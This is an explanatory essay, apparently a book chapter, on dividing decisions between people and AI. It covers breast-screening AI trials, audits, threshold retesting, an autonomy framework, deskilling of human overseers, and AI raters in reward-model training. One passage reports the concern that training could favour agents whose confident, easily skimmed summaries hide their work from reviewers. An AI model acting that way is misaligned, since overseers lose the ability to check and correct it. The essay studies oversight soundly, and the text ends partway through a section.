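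Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's AI on old mammograms from 115,973 British women, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016. The AI flagged 54.1 per cent of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, and the first radiologist had flagged 43.7 per cent. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that doctors found up to three years later. Among women without cancer, the AI cleared 94.3 per cent and the radiologist 95.2 per cent.

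A replay is cheap and puts nobody at risk, so researchers can use it to try out different arrangements. In one simulation, replacing the second radiologist with the AI cut total reading time by 32 per cent and raised detection by 17.7 per cent, but it also led to 60 per cent more reads to settle disagreements.

Nobody in 2016 saw the AI's marks, so a replay can't show how radiologists would have responded to them. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but in about 42 per cent of those it didn't mark the precise spot. A radiologist who looked where the AI pointed might have seen nothing wrong and cleared the woman despite the flag.

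### Running silently beside people

In a silent run, the model judges new cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its answers. Kelly and colleagues ran one at 12 screening sites in London, with 9,266 women. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first radiologists to read the cases recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent.

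The AI was still about as good as before at ranking images from least to most suspicious. The problem was the threshold for recall, which the researchers had set with images from about eight years earlier. Clinics had since bought new machines, and radiologists had begun to recall fewer healthy women. In the replay, the AI recalled 10.9 per cent of women on one newer type of machine and 6.3 per cent on the older type, which was a hint of the problem.

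After the researchers changed the threshold, the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7 per cent at the first service and 10 per cent at the second. They had aimed for a rate no more than two percentage points above the first radiologist's, which was now 4.7 per cent at both services, so the second service still missed the target. In a live system, many healthy women would have had needless recalls or extra reviews while staff worked out the right threshold.

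A silent run of this size can reveal a doubled recall rate but not a modest rise in missed cancers, because radiologists found only 73 cancers in the whole period. Like a replay, it also doesn't show how people react to the AI.

### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial includes those reactions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, the largest completed one in cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and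 two read those that scored 10.

These are the results after two years, with raw counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
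| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists did 44 per cent less screen reading, which implies that only about one image in eight got a second reader.

The main test was for *non-inferiority*, meaning that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20 per cent, or about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI arrangement passed.

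ecancer reports a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The difference could easily be chance, so passing the test doesn't mean that AI reduced interval cancers. The margin is also a value judgment, because someone had to decide how many extra interval cancers to tolerate in exchange for the new method's other benefits.

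The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is hard to interpret because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Harmless findings are unlikely to account for the whole rise, though, because sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, which are more dangerous than those that haven't spread into surrounding tissue.

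At least one radiologist read every image in the MASAI trial. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide which images get a second reader, but it did not test leaving images unread by any person. Its results also can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the highlighting, and it tested only one AI system on one type of machine, with fairly experienced radiologists.

The British trial EDITH should show how well the findings apply elsewhere. Its planned size is 660,000 women, randomised by clinic day, according to the trial registry ISRCTN. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes three groups, one with standard screening and two that use AI in different ways. A publisher could similarly assign whole books at random to the old or the new arrangement. If it randomised single sentences instead, editors used to the model might also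 check the sentences assigned to the old arrangement differently.

### Limited release and routine use

An organisation can limit a release to a few sites or kinds of case, and it can limit what the AI is allowed to do. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report on a Scottish service where the AI could prompt another review of a woman's images but could not clear her. Two people read each mammogram as usual. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, staff reviewed her images again. Among 10,889 women, the AI prompted 1,345 extra reviews, which led to 55 recalls and 11 additional cancer diagnoses. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. The AI could waste staff time or cause a needless recall, but it couldn't make the readers miss a cancer they would otherwise have caught, unless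 they read less carefully because they knew the AI was there.

The release also exposed a fault that no accuracy test would have found. Old software timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so images from 4,992 women never reached the AI. Two people still read every woman's images, so the fault did no damage.

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) followed 461,818 women in routine screening. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI system, instead of having it assigned as in a randomized trial. The system tagged the least suspicious images as normal and issued a warning if a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious one. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

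Letting the radiologists choose when to use the AI software nearly spoiled the comparison. Some used it to get through the images tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the harder cases in the group without AI. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for this. Their checks suggest the correction worked, but it protects against bias less well than random assignment. The episode is also useful evidence of how people would use the system when nobody controlled them.

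### Images that nobody reads

A Spanish study went further by letting AI alone clear the mammograms it rated as low risk, while two radiologists with AI support read the others. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto reports them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The study included 31,301 women. Under the new arrangement, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent.

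That is one more cancer found for every seven extra recalls, about the same yield as before. But these figures cover only cancers found at screening, and the main danger of leaving images unread is that screening will miss cancers. Those missed cancers can be measured only by following up the women the AI cleared, as in MASAI's two-year follow-up.

In PRAIM, the AI tagged 56.7 per cent of all images as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving those unread. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. But screening would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in images tagged as normal, about 1.2 per cent of all the cancers that group found.

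The true number of cancers in those images may be higher, because the tag could have made radiologists less careful. When at least one radiologist used the AI software, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 images tagged as normal. When neither used it, they found 25 in 107,164, almost twice the rate. Chance could explain the difference, as could radiologists' choices about which images to read with AI. But if less careful reading is the reason, the tag had already removed some of the protection of having a person look at every image.

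*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The final MASAI results and the Spanish study came too late for the review. Neither overturns its conclusion, though the Spanish results make a good case for a randomised trial of unread images. The review also found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a programme needs to test the AI on its own cases rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

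### Auditing what the AI decides alone

Once a model decides cases without human involvement, people find its mistakes only if they check for them. An *audit sample* is a randomly chosen set of these cases, checked independently to estimate how often the model is wrong.

Suppose the publisher's model makes decisions on 10,000 sentences a month without an editor. Each month an editor picks 300 of them at random and researches each one without seeing the model's decision. At five minutes a sentence, this takes 25 hours, while checking all 10,000 would take about 830.

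If the editor finds six errors in 300 sentences, the estimated error rate is 2 per cent, or about 200 errors in the month's 10,000 sentences. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, or 70 to 430 errors. One month's audit is therefore a rough guide. To halve the width of the interval, the editor would have to check about 1,200 sentences.

The publisher also needs to decide in advance what result would count as a warning. Suppose it investigates whenever the editor finds 11 or more errors:

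| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 | Chance of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 4% |
| 4% | 12 | 66% |

This rule gives a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate doubles, the audit has a 66 per cent chance of catching it in the first month and an 88 per cent chance within two months.

Small groups need extra checks, as they did in the original test. If 500 of the 10,000 sentences concern living people, the audit will include only about 15 of them. Even if the model got one in ten sentences about living people wrong, there would be a 21 per cent chance of finding no errors among those 15. The publisher could check another 100 such sentences each month and keep a separate count for them.

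An audit of this size is nearly useless for detecting very rare failures, as the rule of three implies. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,800 images that the AI had tagged as normal, so a sample of 300 of those images would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one such cancer. Screening programmes have to rely on records of interval cancers, which take years to accumulate, and on quicker but indirect signs such as the recall rate. A stable recall rate is only mildly reassuring, because an AI could recall the usual number of women but select the wrong ones.

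### Retesting after a model changes

A new model version can be more accurate and still make the whole system worse, because its confidence may mean something different. In this invented example of deferral, editors are right about 90 per cent of the sentences they receive. The old model would make 600 errors in 10,000 sentences if it judged them all, and the new one would make 500:

| Arrangement | Model keeps | Model's errors | Editors judge | Editors' errors | Total errors |
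|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 90% threshold | 8,000 | 160 | 2,000 | 200 | 360 |
| New model, 90% threshold | 9,800 | 450 | 200 | 20 | 470 |
| New model, 98% threshold | 8,500 | 130 | 1,500 | 150 | 280 |

The new model is overconfident, so at the old threshold it keeps sentences that it should hand over. The publisher benefits from the better model only after retesting the threshold. The share of work best left to people can also shrink, as it did in the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

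Organisations don't always retest. The vendor of the Scottish system recommended recalibrating it before the evaluation, but the service kept thresholds from an earlier study because it lacked the time and would have needed new approvals. The AI then flagged 14.6 per cent of images, up from 13.0 per cent in the earlier study. By contrast, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a developer that used 10,000 past cases from each screening centre to choose that centre's threshold, and planned to do the same before any clinical use.

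Language models change too quickly for a full trial of every version. MASAI, for example, enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the stages that take less time and effort. The publisher could run the old and new versions on the same few hundred recent sentences, research those where they disagree, choose a new threshold, and run the new version silently for a few weeks. It would need another randomised trial only if the arrangement changed, for example if the model began to clear sentences that an editor used to read.

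The publisher should repeat these checks whenever anything else that affects the verdicts changes, such as the instructions to the model, its search tool or the subject of the books. If the publisher rents the model, it should ask for a fixed version and for notice of updates. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI model in the German system changed three times during the study, so the study's results describe a mixture of versions.

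### Letting an AI earn autonomy

Some organisations may want a standing rule for when a model can work with less supervision. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes one for office teams, the Human-AI Integration Framework, which has four tiers. At tier 1 the AI helps a person do the work, and at tier 2 a person reviews everything the AI produces. At tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, and at tier 4 the AI works within set limits while people handle exceptions and carry out occasional audits.

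The team rates each type of task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has performed on it so far. A matrix then gives the default tier. These are four of its seven rows:

| Task and track record | Little harm | Medium harm | Great harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | 4 | 3 | 2 |
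| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderately defined and verifiable, emerging record | 2 | 1 | No AI |
| No record | 1 (pilot) | 1 (pilot) | No AI |

A model's record on a type of task includes only its work on that type. A model that has checked geographical claims perfectly for a year still starts with no record on claims about living people, whatever its benchmark scores. This is the framework's most useful rule, because models' abilities are so uneven across tasks.

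Bara makes promotion slower than demotion because teams under pressure tend to give AI too much autonomy too early. Bara recommends at least three work cycles without a critical error before the AI moves from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4. The AI is demoted immediately if it makes a critical error, if it makes too many errors in two consecutive cycles, or if there aren't enough people to check its work. Any team member can demote it without approval.

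The framework has had no field test, and Bara describes its numbers as estimates. Some look wrong for large or small volumes. The suggested rate at the start of tier 3 is to check 20 per cent of cases, but precision depends mainly on the number of checks, not the percentage. For 10,000 sentences that would be 2,000 checks, more than the publisher needs, while for 50 sentences it would be ten, which would reveal almost nothing.

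The rules also conflict in the bottom right-hand corner of the matrix. If an AI with no record isn't allowed to do high-harm work, it can never build a record there. Silent running would solve this, because it produces evidence on the right type of task while people still make every decision. With two-week cycles, an AI would need 32 weeks to get from tier 1 to tier 4. If each new version had to start again, most models would be obsolete before they reached tier 4.

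### When to send a decision back to people

A rise in the model's error rate isn't enough reason to return the work to people, because they may still do worse. If the model's rate has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, but editors get 10 per cent of the same kinds of sentence wrong, handing everything back would more than double the errors. To compare them, the publisher has to audit some of the editors' verdicts in the same way as the model's, and weight the errors by how serious they are.

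The rise is a reason to find out where the new errors are. Suppose all 200 are in the 500 sentences about living people. The model's error rate on those sentences has gone from 2 to 42 per cent, while editors get about 7 per cent wrong. The editors should therefore take back claims about living people, and the model should keep the rest.

Other evidence justifies acting before anyone has measured an error rate. If the model passes a libel, the publisher should stop it from clearing similar sentences until someone knows the cause, because a model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. The publisher should be just as cautious after an untested update or a sudden change in how many sentences the model flags. It should also take work back from the model if it has nobody to do the audit, since it could no longer tell whether the original comparison still held.

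People don't always have to take over. In London the remedy was to set a new threshold, and after a bad update the publisher could return to the previous version. Whatever it chooses, the publisher needs to know beforehand whether its editors have time for the work. The 500 sentences about living people would take about 42 hours a month, which a small team could manage, but the full 10,000 would require five or six full-time editors.

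## What the allocation does to the people who remain

If a publisher hands the checking of claims about living people back from its model to its editors, the editors have to be good at it. The publisher measured their accuracy when they were checking sentences all day. After a year in which the model did most of the checking, that score may be too high.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Those tasks can take more skill than the old job did, and they give people less chance to acquire it. At the publisher, the process might go like this:

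1. The publisher tests its editors while they check every kind of sentence, then gives the model the kinds on which it does better.
2. The editors get less practice. Bainbridge points out that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback.
3. They also know less about the job in hand. Plant operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An editor who receives one sentence from an unfamiliar book has no such preparation.
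4. The sentences that still reach the editors are the hard and strange ones, so they need more skill than before and have less.
5. Experienced editors retire. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were living off the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.
6. The publisher repeats its test. The editors score lower, so the rule of choosing the more reliable party gives the model even more of the work.

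The last step isn't in Bainbridge's paper, but it follows from applying the rule repeatedly. The decline in editors' skill may do no harm. Editors got 80% of sums and unit conversions right and the model got 99%, so the publisher has little reason to keep its editors in practice at arithmetic. The decline matters where the publisher still relies on editors to make the remaining decisions, check the model or take over from it.

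Bainbridge supported this argument with a few studies of operators and did not test the whole sequence. The later experiments on the lumberjack effect tested part of it, with mixed results for complex work.

### Watching for errors that hardly ever come

Watching a reliable machine is hard to do for long. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

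*Complacency* is a related problem, in which people check a machine too little because it has worked well so far. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while software monitored the engine gauges. The software sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to catch. They caught 82 per cent of the missed faults when the software's reliability kept changing, but 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Participants who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions, so the problem came from combining constant reliability with other work. An editor who reviews a model's verdicts between other duties is normally in the same situation.

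Even the best software in that experiment missed about one fault in eight. Suppose an editor reviews 60 of the model's verdicts a day, or 300 a week. The editor catches 90 per cent of the model's errors and wrongly objects to 2 per cent of its correct verdicts:

| Model is right | Errors per week | Chance of a day without errors | Share of the editor's objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
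| 90% | 30 | 0.2% | 83% |
| 99% | 3 | 55% | 31% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 94% | 4% |

With a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the editor sees no errors on more than half of days. If a tenth of the errors concern living people, the editor sees one of these about every three weeks, which is very little practice at recognising them. About two in three of the editor's objections are also wrong, even though the editor is as skilled as in the top row. Someone who keeps finding that the model was right may reasonably start to object less, and will then miss more real errors.

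### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres, covering about three months before and three months after they began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After the change, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, and the study compared only examinations done without it.

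Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics object that the two groups of patients differed. Those in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could adjust less well for the reasons for the examinations, which were unknown for 37 per cent of patients. Other critics, whom Margondai and colleagues summarise, note that the study included only 19 doctors and that the paper doesn't report how long they spent looking.

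The doctors also became much busier, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the fall. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with AI. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3 per cent on the days with AI. That is lower than the rate before the doctors had AI, although randomised trials of such systems found an average gain of about eight percentage points. Either the doctors got worse with AI as well as without it, or something else changed, such as the patients or the workload.

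Another objection is that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, the same proportion as in the main result, but this measure varies too much between patients for a study of this size to rule out chance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because the rate at which doctors found them hardly changed.

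*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offered a different reading. It argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result. They also raised a problem for comparisons of people with AI. If doctors in a trial have already lost some skill through using AI, their results without it will be too low, and the trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

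### What the follow-up studies found

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

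| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and the benefit did not clearly last. Their final figure is also uncertain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and by then the group had had many months to improve anyway.

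The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a real loss might fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian results are also consistent with a modest loss. An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegians. Both intervals include a fall of about two to five percentage points from a starting rate of 28 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

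Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal, but three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. The colonoscopy research therefore gives hospitals good reason to measure how well their doctors perform without AI, but not to assume their performance has fallen.

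### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who supervise agents get fewer chances to look for evidence, doubt a conclusion or do the work themselves, and so lose the abilities that supervision requires. They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, and tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries over agents that make their work easy to check.

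Very little of the paper's evidence concerns agents directly. In the part on how abilities decline, only three of the cited sources are about people overseeing agents: a study of software developers, a blog post and a Reddit post. The rest concern chatbots, medicine and older automation, and include the Polish colonoscopy study. The study of developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they don't show that the developers had once been better at oversight. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over months.

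There is better evidence that overseers tire within a session, as Anthropic's testers did when they developed approval fatigue. But a tired reviewer may recover after a night's sleep, while someone who has lost a skill has to relearn it.

Research on earlier tools gives some reason to doubt the broader claim. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another meta-analysis, of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The causation may partly run the other way, since people in cognitive decline are likely to stop using computers.

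Other tools have done more harm. People who habitually navigated by GPS had worse spatial memory than other people, and it declined faster over three years. Casner and others found in 2014 that pilots who relied on automation largely kept their hand-flying skills but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

The calculator studies are good evidence against a general decline in thinking, but an allocation can fail if editors lose only the particular skill that the publisher still needs from them. The pilots are the closer comparison, because people who supervise a machine have to diagnose failures. Language models may also have larger effects than calculators, because they can take over the reasoning itself and not only a step within it. Margondai and colleagues treat this as an open question, and nobody has the long-term data to settle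 it.

### Blame without control

Suppose the publisher puts an editor's name on every sentence that its model clears. The editor signs off 300 sentences in an eight-hour day, which allows 96 seconds for each. Researching a sentence takes five minutes, so the editor could properly check only 96 of them. If one of the other 204 turns out to be libellous, the publisher can say that a person approved it, but even a careful editor could not have checked all 300.

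The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bainbridge had described the same kind of job as "very boring but very responsible". More time would not always help. If a plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, Bainbridge asks, how can a person judge which of its decisions to accept?

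Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, argue that better AI makes the problem worse, because its remaining mistakes are harder to recognise. They conclude that people are unsuited to act as a "firewall" for its errors or to bear responsibility for them. This goes too far as a general rule, because an editor who has a source can check a date regardless of how the model arrived at it. The argument is stronger where the reviewer has no independent way to find the answer, as when an AI weighs more data than a person could read.

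Misplaced blame also distorts the comparison between people and AI. If the publisher records the libel as the editor's mistake, editors will look less reliable in its figures and the model more reliable, although the model made the original error. The record should show who made the error, who could have caught it, and whether they had the time and information to do so.

### Remedies and their evidence

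One remedy is regular practice without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off. The best support comes from the 1996 flight-simulator experiment, in which ten minutes of manual control improved people's later monitoring. But regular practice may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if their skill did decline, that much unaided work failed to prevent it.

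Feedback may determine whether people keep their skills. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, but an editor can compare a verdict with a researched answer. The publisher's monthly audit could double as practice, because an editor researches 300 sentences without seeing the model's decisions. Most of the sentences will be easy, so the publisher should add some from the kinds of work it might need to take back from the model.

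A company can also plant known errors among a model's verdicts and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport security, where software inserts images of threats into X-rays of luggage. That research is about using the images to measure how well screeners perform, so it does not establish that planted errors keep people alert, but the measurement is valuable anyway. The publisher needs roughly 35 errors to estimate a catch rate of about 90 per cent to within ten points. At three real errors a week, that takes 12 weeks, and someone else has to find the ones the editor missed. Planting 12 errors a week shortens this to three weeks.

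Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. The publisher should therefore tell editors that it plants errors, and remove any they miss before the book goes to print. Mitchell and colleagues add that planting errors is a form of surveillance, and that managers could misuse it to rate staff.

Rotating people between tasks during the day has some support as a remedy for tiredness, since attention fades within a session. But someone who moves from reviewing one agent to reviewing another gets no practice at the underlying work. People also need time to catch up after each move, and Bainbridge's operators needed up to half an hour to understand the state of the plant. Rotating editors between reviewing and doing their own research would give them practice at the research, and letting them stay with one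 book would reduce the time they spend catching up.

The remaining remedy is for people to reach their own judgment before they see the AI's. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) explains why this should help engineers who look for hazards in a new machine. An engineer who starts from an AI's list tends to think in its categories, spends time verifying its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubts any hazard it left out. Siddique's mathematical model assumes that independent work removes all three effects, so the model isn't evidence that such work removes them. The advice experiments by DeepMind and by Shi and colleagues support the remedy better, because people in them often adopted an AI's wrong answer.

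Judging first is the most promising of these remedies for the publisher because it also gives editors practice and keeps a current record of their unaided accuracy. For that record, editors should judge a random sample of sentences as well as the doubtful or high-stakes ones. This remedy works only if managers allow enough time, but Siddique expects them to shorten deadlines once they see an AI produce a first draft in minutes.

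Warning people about AI's mistakes takes fewer resources but doesn't seem to be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works.

For some failures, it is better not to depend on human skill. Bainbridge recommended that a process shut down automatically when that is simple and cheap, and that designers provide a reliable automatic response when a failure develops too fast for anyone to understand it. If neither is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. A publisher has an easier option than a nuclear plant, because it can delay a book if its model breaks down and its editors are out of practice.

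## Using AI to supervise AI

A publisher whose editors are short of time or out of practice may ask a second model to check the first one's work. AI companies do this on a much larger scale. To train and test a model, somebody has to rate its answers, choose the better of two answers and flag misconduct, and people can't make all of these judgments. A model that makes them is called an *AI rater*. Dividing the judgments between people and AI raters is another allocation problem, with the added risk that a rater's mistakes can end up in the next model.

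### How a rating becomes a training signal

Much of this work consists of comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes two ways to use these choices. Developers can train the model on them directly, or they can first train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that a reward model can score any output after learning from comparatively few human judgments.

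The usual kind of reward model assumes that a rater's choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices. If raters choose the true sentence over the false one 92 per cent of the time, the true sentence's score ends up about ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.4 points higher.

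The pattern of a rater's mistakes can matter more than their number. Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, 100 of them about disputed borders, and each gets 80 pairs wrong, making both 92 per cent accurate. One rater's mistakes are spread evenly, so true sentences score 2.4 points higher than false ones on every subject. The other rater's mistakes are all about borders, with the false sentence chosen in 80 of the 100 border pairs. False sentences about borders therefore score 1.4 points higher than true ones, and training pushes the main model towards them.

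Models don't copy every mistake in their training labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. They looked at test questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. Larger models trained on the smaller models' labels still got 71.9 per cent of these right, apparently by using what they already knew. Models are more likely to copy mistakes when they have no better knowledge to use instead.

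### Choosing which comparisons people judge

People can contribute to ratings without making many themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI raters nearly the same written guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples for each comparison. People can also judge only the comparisons an AI rater is likely to get wrong, if someone can predict which those are.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, made that prediction with a reward model. Their method works like this:

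1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every comparison.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, and it picks up the strongest patterns in them.
3. For each comparison, they subtract the score of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. A large gap means that the label fits the patterns. A gap near zero or below it means that the label may be wrong.
4. They reverse the labels that conflict most with the patterns, and send the next most doubtful ones to people.
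5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, which they count several times over, and on the AI labels that fit best. Then they repeat the process.

On a set of chatbot replies, accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6 per cent when people labelled 6 per cent of the comparisons. On a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent when people labelled 7 per cent. Repeating the process without human labels brought almost no improvement.

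The researchers also trained language models on the different sets of labels. They measured how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of the same model before this training:

| Source of labels | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
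| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right comparisons for people to label clearly made their work more productive. It is less certain that a few well-chosen human labels work better than a full set, because the judge in this test was an AI. The human labels also came from the datasets that supplied the answer key, so they were correct by definition. Real annotators would make mistakes on the doubtful comparisons, as DeepMind's raters did on the sentences its AI passed to them.

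Consistent mistakes by GPT-4o are a bigger problem for this method in training than in ordinary fact-checking, because the reward model learns them as patterns. The wrong labels then fit well, so people never see them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check some of the best-fitting labels at the start, but these checks cover less than 0.1 per cent of the data. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is fewer than 100 checks. Even if they found no mistakes, the error rate could still be 3 per cent by the rule of three.

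### The value of a second checker

A developer could instead have another AI rater check the first one's labels. How much this helps depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same cases. If they are wrong at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on a share *p*₁*p*₂ of cases. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share is:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

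For two raters that are each wrong on 80 cases in 1,000, that gives:

| Correlation of mistakes | Cases both get wrong | Share of one rater's mistakes that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 74% |
| 0.56 | 48 | 40% |
| 1 | 80 | 0% |

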